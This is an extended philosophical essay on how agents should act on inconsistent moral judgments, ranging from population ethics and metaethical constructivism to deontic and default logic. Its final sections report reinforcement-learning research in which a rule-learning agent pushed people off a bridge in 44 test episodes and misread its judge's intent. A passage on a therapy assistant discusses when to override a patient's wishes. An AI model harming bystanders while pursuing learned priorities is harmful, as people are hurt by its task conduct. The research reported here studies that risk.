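|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 80 | 160,000 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 10.7 | about 11 million |
| 20 | about 1 billion | 1.15 | about 1.2 billion |

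Each round seems an improvement, so the last population should be better than the first. But many people believe that a world of 1,000 excellent lives is better than a world of a billion lives barely worth living. Parfit called the opposite view the Repugnant Conclusion.

The argument has a gap. Even if adding people doesn't make things worse, the larger population may not be at least as good, because the two populations might not be comparable. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius closed this gap by proving that some sets of moral convictions conflict even if we allow populations to be incomparable.

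### One of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Some philosophers respond to Parfit by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, starts from a conclusion that is harder to accept, which he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, suppose one population has 1,000 people with welfare of 100, while another has 1,000 people suffering at −100 and another 300,000 with lives barely worth living at 1. On a view that counts only total welfare, the second population is better, with a total of 200,000 against 100,000. Someone who gives more weight to suffering than to happiness could accept Parfit's conclusion and still reject this one.

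His theorem concerns any ordering of populations by the relation "at least as good as". The ordering must be transitive, but it need not rank every pair. He assumes that there are only finitely many levels of welfare between any two levels, so that "slightly higher" can mean the next level up. The theorem uses five conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- Egalitarian Dominance: If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
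- General Non-Extreme Priority: For any welfare level, there is a number *n* such that *n* people with very high welfare and one person at that level are at least as good as *n* people with very low positive welfare and one person at the next level up, whoever else exists.
- Non-Elitism: For any level X and any level Y at least two steps below it, there is a number *n* such that *n* + 1 people one step below X are at least as good as one person at X and *n* people at Y. This holds whoever else exists, as long as their welfare is between Y and X inclusive.
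- Weak Non-Sadism: There is some negative level and some number of people such that adding any number of people at any positive level is at least as good as adding that number of people at the negative level, whoever else exists.
- Weak Quality Addition: For any existing population, there is some number of people with very high welfare, and some number at some negative level, such that adding the first group is at least as good as adding the second group together with any number of people with very low positive welfare.

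A condition that uses the terms "very low" and "very high" need only hold for some range of levels starting at the lowest positive one, and some threshold above that range, rather than for fixed levels. The theorem is that no ordering satisfies all five conditions.

If "at least as good as" is transitive, the theorem proves that at least one of the five conditions is false, but it doesn't show which one. Someone who believes all five is in a similar position to the funder, who has to give up at least one preference but can't tell from the cycle which one. The resemblance is close because, as Eckersley explains in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, theorems of this kind work by constructing a cycle of outcomes. Unlike the funder, though, someone who believes all five conditions can't attribute the conflict to a brochure or a flattering director, and may still find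 every condition convincing after understanding the proof.

### Is there always an acceptable repair?

Some people can easily reject one of the conditions because they never believed it. Most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making some people happier can compensate for someone else's suffering, which Simon Knutsson denies. General Non-Extreme Priority, for instance, allows a large enough gain in happiness for others to outweigh a slight reduction in one person's suffering. Knutsson considers such trade-offs immoral, so he doesn't think these theorems count against his view. He can therefore be consistent, but his reply doesn't help someone who thinks that enough happiness can outweigh a small amount of suffering.

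Giving up one condition may not be enough, because Arrhenius has proved several theorems with different conditions. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* tabulates six of them, all of which use Egalitarian Dominance. Only two use Dominance Addition, the principle that making existing people better off while adding lives worth living does not make things worse. Someone who escapes a version of Parfit's argument by rejecting this principle still has to answer the other four theorems.

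Other philosophers question the assumption about levels of welfare. They suggest that no finite series of slight reductions could lead from an excellent life to one that is barely worth living. If so, some ways of ranking populations can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions, for example by giving certain very good lives priority over any number of poorer ones. But similar theorems that don't rely on the assumption hold for choices whose effects on the population are uncertain. Since the effects of real choices are nearly always uncertain, this reply is of limited practical help.

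One could also deny that "better than" is transitive, as Larry Temkin argues we may have to in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). Someone who did so could keep all five convictions, but her judgments would still form a cycle, so no utility function could represent them.

A machine could try to find a compromise between the convictions. Eckersley considers several ways to do this, such as weighting each moral theory or holding a kind of parliamentary vote among the theories, and argues that the theorems apply to all these methods. He also argues that learning values from people's feedback does not avoid the problem, because the conflict will appear in their pairwise choices too. He prefers to make the system's objectives uncertain.

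People may also reject a compromise that is meant to represent them. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong describes people who value a simple moral theory so much that they would consider a mixture of 99.99% of that theory and 0.01% of something else much worse than the pure version. He also notes that some people would reject any reward function that a machine calculated for them, because they don't want to be told what they value. If they would object equally to every result, he thinks the machine might as well ignore the objection, but that means giving up on finding a repair they accept.

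Perhaps many decisions can be made without repairing the inconsistency. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* suggests that, given the facts about climate change, every theory of population ethics might recommend the same policy. The paradoxes would remain, but they wouldn't affect that decision. Similarly, if the funder could support a fourth charity that she always prefers to A, B and C, she could choose it without resolving the cycle.

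When the theories disagree, she may not find an acceptable repair. Seeing the conflict might lead her to reject a condition she had believed, and she could then be consistent without regret. But if she still believes all five conditions and transitivity, any consistent ranking will contradict something she believes. She might agree to use one because she has to make a decision, but her agreement would not show that it represents what she values.

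## What does an agent with inconsistent judgments have reason to do?

Someone who can't find an acceptable repair may still have to act. If the funder's deadline is today, she has to decide even though her judgments conflict. Which grant she has most reason to give depends on where reasons come from. Some philosophers think a person's reasons depend on her attitudes, so a conflict in her attitudes may leave her reasons unsettled. Others think that facts about the charities give her reasons whatever her attitudes are.

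### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street bases reasons on attitudes in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. On her view, what makes X a reason for someone to do Y is that the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons.

*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) explains that a judgment withstands scrutiny if it follows from the person's other judgments together with the ordinary facts. Street has an unusual account of what follows from a judgment. Suppose someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, meaning reason enough to settle the matter, and knows that flying is the only way to do it. Street thinks she can't also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to get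 on a plane. If she said so, she would be failing to make the judgment about Rome, rather than making a bad one, much as someone without children fails to be a parent.

People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. The traveller has a reason to get on a plane even if she doesn't know that flying is the only way to get to Rome, because this reason follows from her judgment about Rome and a fact about transport. But no value is wrong in itself. In another of Street's examples, a creature that values only its survival has reason not to eat a poisonous plant, and a creature that values only its death has reason to eat it. Neither value is a mistake, because neither creature has another value to test it against.

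### What follows from an inconsistent set?

In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion. Ravi believes that income taxes are legitimate and, because he rejects all taxes, that they are not. It follows from his first belief that either income taxes are legitimate or he has reason to burn his savings. His second belief rules out the first option, so he has reason to burn his savings. The same steps would lead to any other conclusion. If "withstands scrutiny" meant "follows by classical logic", anyone with one contradiction in her judgments would have reason to do everything.

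Street's definition tests each judgment only against the person's *other* judgments, but this doesn't solve the problem. When Ravi tests a judgment about his savings, the others still include both of his beliefs about tax. The funder, by contrast, loses all three of her preferences. Her preferences for A over B and B over C imply that A is better than C, so her preference for C over A fails the test, and each of the other two fails in the same way.

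*Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) gives a more exact definition. A person ought to do something if and only if she does it in every possible world in which all her beliefs are true and she carries out all her plans. Suppose the funder plans to fund one of the three grants, and also plans never to fund a grant when she could fund one she prefers. She cannot carry out both plans in any possible world, so every action trivially meets the condition. The definition therefore implies that she ought to fund A, that she ought not to fund A, and that she ought to burn the money.

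Schwartz and Velasco also offer a looser definition, for cases in which several actions would serve a person's ends. It ranks her options by how well they satisfy her values, and she ought to do whatever all the top options have in common. This avoids the absurd result. Each grant goes against one of the funder's preferences, so if the ranking only counts how many preferences a grant goes against, the grants tie, and she ought to fund one of them but no grant in particular. If the ranking also considers how often she acts on each preference, A comes first, because it goes against only the one she acts on least often. Schwartz and Velasco insist that the ranking function is independent of the person's values, so the funder's values don't determine which ranking to use.

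Street has other ways to avoid the problem. She denies that anyone can judge, in full awareness, both that X is a reason to do Y and that it isn't, as Sankaran (2014) notes in *Two Essays on Constructivism*. So a person could hold contradictory judgments only if she hadn't noticed the contradiction. Greif adds that Street did not originally use "follow" to mean logical entailment, although in 2012 she wrote that reasons follow "as a logical or instrumental matter", which is more exposed to the objection.

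### When two deep convictions clash

Street avoids contradiction mainly by giving some judgments priority over others. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, discusses Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts. Street answers that the judgment that is more deeply Beth's prevails. Depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgment and how central it is among her judgments. Living a long life matters to much else that she values, so she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili. If we start from a person's deepest judgments and accept others only where they fit, the accepted judgments stay consistent and nothing absurd follows from them.

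*Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a summary of Street's article, describes two other responses to a conflict. The person may already have a view, often unspoken, about how to trade one value off against the other. Street's example is Alex, who values both smoking and his future health. If he has plans for his seventies that require good health, he may be giving his health too little weight by his own standards. The other response is to accept that there is a dilemma. Street is reluctant to do this, because she thinks many apparent dilemmas come from a lack of knowledge.

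Suppose the funder's two deepest convictions are that she must give where her money saves the most lives and that she must keep her word. She promised this year's grant to C, and has now learned that A would save far more lives than B or C. Street's method may still give an answer. Perhaps the funder already thinks that saving lives takes priority over keeping promises, or perhaps C's director would release her from the promise. But suppose she knows all the relevant facts, her two convictions are equally strong and central, and she has no view about which takes priority. What she has conclusive reason to do would then depend on which conviction she considered first. According to Greif, Street thinks that if a person's reasons depended on something so arbitrary, there would be no fact of the matter about what they were. The funder would have to make a radical choice, a choice based on no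 reason.

She might still get a partial answer. Funding B would neither save the most lives nor keep her promise, so by either conviction she should fund A or C.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that, on Street's account, some people with inconsistent judgments have no reason to do either of the things they judge they ought to do. Suppose someone at a café judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup, fully aware that she is making both judgments. On Street's account, neither is then a genuine judgment, so neither gives her a reason. She has no reason to order either dish, although she thinks she ought to have lunch and knows that both are nutritious and cheap. One reply is that she has a reason to take any means that would be enough to get her lunch. But the same principle would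 give anyone who ought to relieve her hunger a reason to kill herself, since that would also end the hunger, even if she is sure she has no such reason.

This objection is weaker in the funder's case. She judges that saving lives counts in favour of A and that her promise counts in favour of C. These judgments are compatible, because people often have some reason to do each of two things they can't do together. Only her verdicts about which grant she ought to fund contradict each other. A constructivist can therefore say that she has a strong reason to fund A and a strong reason to fund C, but no conclusive reason to fund either. This answer doesn't work for the person at the café, because she doesn't take the nutrition or the price to be a reason.

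### Does constructivism smuggle in values?

Street claims that her theory describes what valuing involves without assuming that anything in particular is valuable. Greif argues that the priority rule, which tells people to start with their stronger values, goes beyond this. Suppose Joe values his health more than smoking, but starts from his enjoyment of smoking and concludes that he doesn't need to live longer. Joe may be reasoning badly, but he is still valuing things. The rule is therefore not part of what it is to value something, and looks like a substantive standard that Street has added. If she gives it up, people whose values conflict will have different reasons depending on which value they start from.

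Greif also finds the rule too vague to apply in many cases. A closeted lesbian may have one strong value on one side and several weaker ones on the other, tied to her religion, her moral upbringing and her fear of rejection. Neither the rule nor the concept of valuing determines whether the weaker values can together outweigh the strong one.

Street anticipated the charge and replied that the rule gives priority to Beth's deepest judgments only because the question is about Beth's reasons, and Beth is in an important sense to be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. The Harvard handout objects that getting from who Beth is to what she has reason to do takes a substantive assumption. It makes a similar point about the Rome case. If I judge that my brother has conclusive reason to go to Rome, then by my lights he has a reason to fly, but he may not really have one. So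 even if something is a reason by a person's own lights, concluding that she has that reason takes a further assumption.

Schwartz and Velasco reply that no further principle is necessary. On their account, to say that someone ought to do something just means that her beliefs and plans entail doing it. They compare this with ordinary logic, where a person can draw a conclusion from her premises without first accepting an extra premise that she should draw it. The comparison works well when her judgments are consistent, but when they conflict, somebody has to choose a ranking function or a rule of priority, and different choices lead to different conclusions. Greif's criticism therefore seems right about the cases that matter most here, though a constructivist could accept one modest assumption about priority and still base the rest of a person's reasons on her own values.

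It may also be hard to tell a mistake from a change of values. Suppose Alex realises that his plans give him decisive reason to stop smoking, but says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. Greif argues that Street has no way to tell whether Alex is underestimating the value of his health or now cares about it less. Alex's other attitudes would provide some evidence. For example, if he still makes plans for his seventies, he probably hasn't changed his values.

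Greif's last objection is that errors can create reasons. Suppose the funder reasons badly and gives up a judgment that would have withstood scrutiny. Her remaining judgments may then support different conclusions, which become true for her. Street can say that she made a mistake at the time, but may have no basis for telling her to return to the judgment she gave up. This is a particular risk for someone trying to remove an inconsistency, because if she does it badly, her reasons could change to support the result.

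### Sound deliberation and ideal coherence

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams also tied reasons to a person's attitudes. On his account, someone has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motivations, which include her loyalties and projects as well as her desires. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because his motivation to do so depends on a false belief.

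An inconsistency is much less of a problem here than in a theory based on entailment. The funder can deliberate from her concern for lives to funding A, and from her concern for promises to funding C. This gives her a reason for each, but it doesn't give her a reason to burn the money. Bernard Williams counted weighing conflicting motivations as part of deliberation, so she may find that one concern matters more to her. But he also thought that what a person could conclude by deliberating was partly indeterminate, since imagination can create new desires. The funder might therefore deliberate soundly and end up funding either A or C.

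Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) sets a more demanding standard, on which someone has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no relevant false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as possible. She might do this by adopting a general desire that explains and justifies her more specific ones, much as someone using Rawls's method looks for principles behind particular judgments.

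The ideal self gives advice rather than setting an example. Smith discusses a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A fully rational player would shake hands, but he would want his angry self to stay away. Similarly, C's brochure would not distract a fully rational funder, but she might want the actual funder to put the brochures away before comparing the grants.

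This works well if there is one most coherent set of desires that the funder could reach. If there are several, her ideal selves may give different advice. Smith accepted that claims about reasons presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, and that if they would not, there are no such reasons. He was optimistic that they would agree, because moral argument sometimes produces agreement. But his theory needs everyone's ideal selves to agree, so it is a problem for the theory if even one person's ideal selves would disagree with each other.

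### Reasons that don't depend on the agent

Theories that base reasons on attitudes can also have disturbing implications about consistent people. On these theories, a fully coherent Caligula who valued torturing people would have reason to torture them. Street accepts this, but thinks such characters seem less clearly mistaken once we imagine them in detail.

T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit draw the opposite conclusion. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon treats the idea of a reason as basic and doesn't think we can explain it in terms of what anyone wants. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, classes him as a constructivist about only one part of morality. Parfit argues in *On What Matters* (2011) that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, simply because of what agony is like. If reasons depended on desires, someone who didn't want to avoid future agony, even after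 ideal deliberation, might have no such reason.

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. His preferences may be coherent, but Parfit thinks they are irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains a reading of the case as a conflict over time, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled a painful operation for Tuesday. Street describes the earlier and later stages of such a person as effectively at war. Someone who thinks reasons are independent of attitudes doesn't have to side with either stage, because on this view the agony counts against the operation throughout.

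On this view, the funder's cycle doesn't change her reasons. If A saves more lives than C, that counts in favour of A however often she chooses C. If her judgments about reasons are inconsistent, at least one of them must be false. A conflict among preferences is weaker evidence of error because, if the earlier supermarket example is sound, reasons can permit each of several attitudes that don't fit together. Parfit also thought that some things are only roughly comparable, so her reasons might permit her to fund either of two grants that are not exactly equal.

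The view helps the funder only if somebody knows what the reasons are. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon argues that we find out what they are by seeking reflective equilibrium, not through a special sense. But the funder's convictions may still conflict after careful reflection, so there may be a right answer that she cannot identify.

Guardo sets out a more general objection from Street. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If this influence had nothing to do with independent truths about reasons, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. Parfit suggested that evolution selected us for our ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for their speed. Street replies that a simpler explanation is that certain values led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the values were correct.

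Street concludes that anyone who believes in independent reasons must either accept a worse scientific explanation or become a sceptic about what we have reason to do. Guardo points out that scepticism could be unattractive and still be true, so the argument casts more doubt on whether we can know independent reasons than on whether they exist. But reasons that nobody can know would not help a trustee who has to choose a grant.

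### Is there reason to be consistent as such?

The funder may have reasons to fund A or C, but that doesn't settle whether she has any reason to remove the inconsistency itself. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny doubted that people have such reasons. He argued that if people always had reason to be rational in this sense, they could create reasons just by having beliefs. Ava, the activist who believes she ought to extinguish all human life, is irrational if she doesn't intend to do it. If that gave her a reason to form the intention, her terrible belief would have given her a reason to act on it.

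A defender of the wide-scope view would reply that Ava has reason only to avoid the combination, which she can do by dropping the belief. Kolodny thinks this misdescribes many requirements of rationality. Ava could not sensibly reason, "I don't intend to do this, so it must not be what I ought to do." She should drop the belief because the evidence for it is bad. While she still has it, rationality requires her to form the intention in response.

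Being disposed to have consistent attitudes is usually useful because it helps people carry out plans, and it would protect the funder from a broker with a money pump. But Kolodny argues that the usefulness of the general disposition doesn't give people a reason to be consistent in every case. If no such broker exists, and the funder could remove her cycle only by giving up a correct preference, consistency might do her no good.

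Kolodny also tries to explain why consistency seems to matter. Someone who believes she has conclusive reason to do something already thinks there is a reason to intend it. The pressure she feels comes from this supposed reason, not from an extra reason to make her attitudes consistent. The explanation is less straightforward for the funder, because her judgments of the grants' merits lead her to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But she may also believe that these three rankings can't all be correct. She would then think that at least one of her preferences is unsupported, and this belief could explain the pressure.

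Michael Bratman defended consistency differently in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), where he argued that people have reason to govern their own lives, and that this requires plans that fit together. If the funder intends both to give her only grant to A and to give it to C, there is no clear answer to where she stands. This gives her a good reason to settle on a plan, but she could settle on A without deciding that her promise to C doesn't matter.

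An agent with inconsistent judgments may have reason to leave the inconsistency unresolved. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. If they are right, becoming consistent could make an agent's desires fit her situation less well.

### What remains when the conflict cannot be removed

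Someone might still believe all five of Arrhenius's conditions after understanding his proof. On Street's theory, if she holds one condition less deeply than the others, they can override it. If she holds all five equally deeply, she may have no conclusive reason either way on the choices where they conflict. Her reasons would still be clear wherever the conditions agree, as in the simple comparisons that Egalitarian Dominance covers. On Bernard Williams's theory, she would have reasons on both sides of the choices where the conditions conflict, but might not be able to weigh them against each other. On Smith's theory, she would have no reason on those choices if fully rational people would disagree about them.

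If an agent's reasons don't depend on her attitudes, there may be a right answer about what she should do even where her convictions don't settle it. A trustee who acted on that answer would have to rely on their own judgment of her reasons. That judgment might be better than hers, but she could fairly deny that the trustee was acting on her values.

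## How can conflicting reasons guide action without being reconciled?

The funder's promise to C conflicts with her conviction that she must save the most lives, which favours A. Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus both denied that such a conflict shows that at least one of her principles is faulty.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams compared conflicting obligations with conflicting desires. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs can't both be true has to give one up, but when two of her desires conflict, the one she doesn't act on often survives as regret. Williams thought obligations are like desires in this way. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may still regret breaking it, and her regret doesn't show that she is confused.

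Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world, whatever situations arose there. She described a card game with two rules: black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. The rules give opposite results when one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, but the cards could fall so that this never happens. Similarly, the funder's two principles are consistent because the charity she promised to support might have been the one that saves the most lives.

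This standard is lenient enough that even the funder's cyclic preferences could pass it. If we wrote them as rules such as "never fund B when A is available", she could obey all the rules in a world where she never had more than two grants to choose from. Arrhenius's five conditions fail it because no ordering of populations could satisfy them all in any world. Marcus's defence therefore covers principles that clash because of circumstances, but not principles that contradict each other.

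### Why the standard logic of "ought" excludes dilemmas

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In its standard version, O(p) means "it ought to be that p", and it is true when p holds in all the best possible worlds, of which there must be at least one. If the funder ought to fund A and also ought not to, then in the best worlds she both funds A and doesn't, which is impossible. The same problem arises if she ought to fund A and ought to fund C but can fund only one, because she would have to fund both in the best worlds. In this logic, a moral dilemma is a contradiction, and a contradiction entails every statement, so it would follow that every act is obligatory.

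Dropping the assumption that obligations never conflict does not fully solve the problem. In *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, Shyam Nair starts from two inferences that seem plainly good. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or do public service, and his religion requires him not to fight, so he ought to do public service. Drivers ought to drive at less than 50 miles per hour, so they ought to drive at less than 100. The second case suggests that if something ought to happen, then whatever logically follows from it ought to happen too.

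Together, these patterns lead from any conflict to absurdity:

1. The funder ought to fund A.
2. She ought not to fund A.
3. She ought to fund A or burn the money. (This follows from 1, as in the speeding case.)
4. She ought to burn the money. (This follows from 2 and 3, as in Smith's case.)

Nair argues that no deontic logic can accept both patterns and avoid this result, if a logic is a theory of which premises guarantee which conclusions. Any such theory is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. It also satisfies cut, meaning that using a conclusion we have already drawn as a premise doesn't change what follows. These two features are enough to make the argument above valid, so good reasoning about obligations must lack at least one of them. It would lack monotonicity, for example, if people sometimes had to withdraw a conclusion when they learned something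 new.

Reasons conflict too, so the difficulty remains even if obligations never conflict. Nair's *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting ‘Ought’s* shows that if you have a reason to meet Sam for a drink and a reason not to, similar principles imply that you have a reason to torture a kitten. He notes that Lou Goble surveyed more than twenty sets of principles for obligations and found trade-offs between explaining cases like Smith's and avoiding such results.

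### Horty's default logic

The philosopher John Horty derives obligations from rules that allow exceptions. His book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) builds on a logic that Raymond Reiter developed for generalisations such as "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists". Thomason's review of the book explains Reiter's example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, so the two generalisations support contradictory conclusions about him. Reiter's logic produces two separate sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't, instead of deriving every statement from the contradiction.

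Horty applies the same idea to reasons for action. A theory in his sense consists of facts, default rules and an order of priority among the rules. Each rule links a fact to an action the fact supports, for example "if you promised to go to dinner, go to dinner". The order may be partial, so it need not rank every rule against every other.

The agent then has to decide which rules to accept. For any set of rules she might accept, we can ask four questions about each rule in the theory:

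- It is *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules she accepts.
- It is *conflicted* if the facts and the conclusions of the rules she accepts rule out what it recommends.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority recommends something incompatible with it.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

Horty proposes that an ideal reasoner accepts a "proper scenario", which is a set containing exactly the rules that bind when she accepts that set.

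Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. She can't both save the child and get to the dinner. One rule links her promise to going to dinner, and another, which has priority, links the child's danger to a rescue. The facts trigger both rules, so we only need to check the four sets of rules she could accept, which are neither rule, the dinner rule alone, the rescue rule alone, and both.

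| Rules she accepts | Rules that bind | Proper scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Rescue | No |
| Dinner | Neither | No |
| Rescue | Rescue | Yes |
| Both | Neither | No |

If she accepts only the dinner rule, the rescue rule defeats it, and going to dinner conflicts with the rescue. If she accepts both rules, both are conflicted because she can't follow both. Only the rescue rule on its own forms a proper scenario, so she ought to save the child.

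She hasn't had to add an exception for drowning children to her principle about promises. If a lifeguard reaches the child first, the rescue rule no longer applies and she ought to go to dinner. The logic is nonmonotonic because learning about the child removes the conclusion that she ought to go to dinner, and learning about the lifeguard restores it.

### Two drowning twins

Priorities can't settle every conflict. In an example of Marcus's, identical twins are in danger and there is time to save only one. Their situations are as similar as possible, so a single principle about saving lives supports two incompatible actions, and there is no basis for giving either action priority.

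Horty's logic represents the case with two rules, one for saving each twin, and each rule on its own forms a proper scenario. What the rescuer ought to do depends on how we read "ought". On the permissive reading, she ought to do something if at least one proper scenario supports it. So she ought to save the first twin and she ought to save the second, but it doesn't follow that she ought to save both, because no proper scenario supports that. On the cautious reading, she ought to do only what every proper scenario supports, which is to save one twin or the other.

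The permissive reading fits Williams's point about regret, since whichever twin she saves, she fails to do something she ought to have done. The cautious reading is a better guide to action, because under it she ought not to walk away, but she may toss a coin. Under the same reading, if the funder prioritizes neither promises nor saving lives over the other, she ought to fund A or C, but not B.

Thomason thinks Horty shows convincingly that both readings are viable. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, consider the permissive reading necessary for norms, because the cautious one discards workable obligations too early. Their concern is reasonable if the aim is to list everything someone would be failing to do. But an agent also has to choose, and Thomason points out that neither reading is suitable for planning. An agent with several good plans needs to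 pick one, and what the plans have in common may not be a coherent plan, just as the funder can't write a cheque to "A or C".

Horty's approach also gives the right answers in Nair's cases. Smith can accept both "fight or serve" and "don't fight", so it follows that he ought to serve. The funder can't accept both "fund A" and "don't fund A", so these belong to different proper scenarios. "Fund A or burn the money" follows only in the scenario with "fund A", so it can't be combined with "don't fund A" to conclude that the funder ought to burn the money.

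The result would be different if "fund A or burn the money" were a separate rule, perhaps because she had promised to do one or the other. She could then accept it together with "don't fund A", and on the permissive reading she ought to burn the money. So cut fails because what she ought to do depends on whether she starts with a claim or only derives it from another. Nair makes a related distinction between derivative and non-derivative reasons in his own solution.

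### Teaching reasons to a machine

Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence have used Horty's logic to design agents that learn reasons by being corrected. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, and Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge on a small grid. People sometimes fall into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also push someone off the bridge by walking into them.

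The agent starts with no moral rules, so it ignores a drowning person and continues its delivery. A "moral judge" then tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds a rule that it should attempt a rescue when someone is drowning, and gives this rule priority over the rules it had been following.

At each step, the agent applies the rules it has learned so far:

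1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge" and "someone is in the water".
2. It checks whether any single move would comply with all the obligations these facts trigger. If not, it adds to the facts that it can't fulfil them all.
3. It works out the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
4. If the chosen scenario requires a rescue, a policy trained for rescues takes over. If it only forbids pushing people, the agent continues its delivery, but a filter blocks moves that would push someone.

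Suppose the agent has learned both rules but no priority between them. When someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person, the agent is equally likely to choose either rule. If it chooses to protect the person on the bridge, a judge who puts rescues first will object. After that one correction, the agent will give the rescue rule priority whenever the two rules conflict.

Dargasz trained the agent's movement policies separately, then gave it 100 episodes of feedback, from which it learned the two rules and the intended priority between them. In a test of 1,000 further episodes, the agent always delivered the package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued them every time. It detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 episodes and pushed someone off the bridge in the same number. Dargasz concludes that it pushed people only when the two obligations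 conflicted, as the priority it had learned allowed.

The test shows that the method can work, but on a very small scale. The agent had to learn only two rules and one priority, and the environment supplied the relevant facts. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the test did not show whether the agent could learn from people, who may disagree or change their minds.

A comparison with another method raises doubts about the pushing. Dargasz also trained an agent on a single reward that combined delivering the package, rescuing people and not pushing anyone, with enough weight on the moral goals that the best policy would always put them first. In its own 1,000 test episodes, this agent also made every delivery. It carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes with someone in the water, and it pushed nobody.

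At least some of the 44 pushes were therefore probably avoidable. The design may create unnecessary conflicts because it treats the rescue policy's preferred move as the only one that complies with the duty to rescue. Pausing for one step to let someone cross the bridge then counts as a violation, even if there is still time to save the person in the water. The reason-based agent has the advantage that an observer can see which rule and which priority led to a push, but it did not behave better.

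An agent can also learn the right reasons and still not act on them as the judge intended. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent had only learned not to bump into people. In another test, a motionless person blocked one of two bridges. An agent trained without the filter had learned to use the blocked bridge, and it made none of its 1,000 deliveries once the filter was on. When trained with the filter on, the agent made all 1,000 by the other bridge.

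### A therapy assistant with three rules

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) later extended the idea to other AI systems, including language models, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. Their design divides an agent into three modules. One uses default rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible, another chooses the most useful action of a permissible kind, and a third blocks impermissible actions. An adviser, who could be a person or a committee, corrects the rules case by case.

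Their main example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The assistant then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and gives it priority over the privacy rule.

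The patient then sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. His request triggers the rule about following his wishes, which conflicts with the new rule about reporting harm. The assistant has learned no priority between them, so it is permitted to follow either. The module that pursues the assistant's ordinary goals chooses, perhaps by estimating how likely the patient is to harm himself.

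This is more sensible than choosing at random, since the probability of harm clearly matters. But Jahn and colleagues separated moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals so that people could inspect and challenge that reasoning. In the hardest case, the decision passes back to the part of the system that is most difficult to inspect. The adviser could add a priority afterwards, but that might be too late for the first patient.

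Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They have not yet systematically evaluated how reliable the full design is, how much it reduces performance, or whether it can learn from real human overseers.

### Where do the priorities come from?

Horty's logic determines what follows from a set of priorities, but it doesn't supply the priorities. Dargasz's judge taught the agent that it may push one person into the water to reach another. Many people would reject this, much as they reject pushing someone into the path of a runaway vehicle to save five others. A judge with the opposite view could have taught the agent the opposite priority just as easily, so the agent's priorities are only as good as the judge's.

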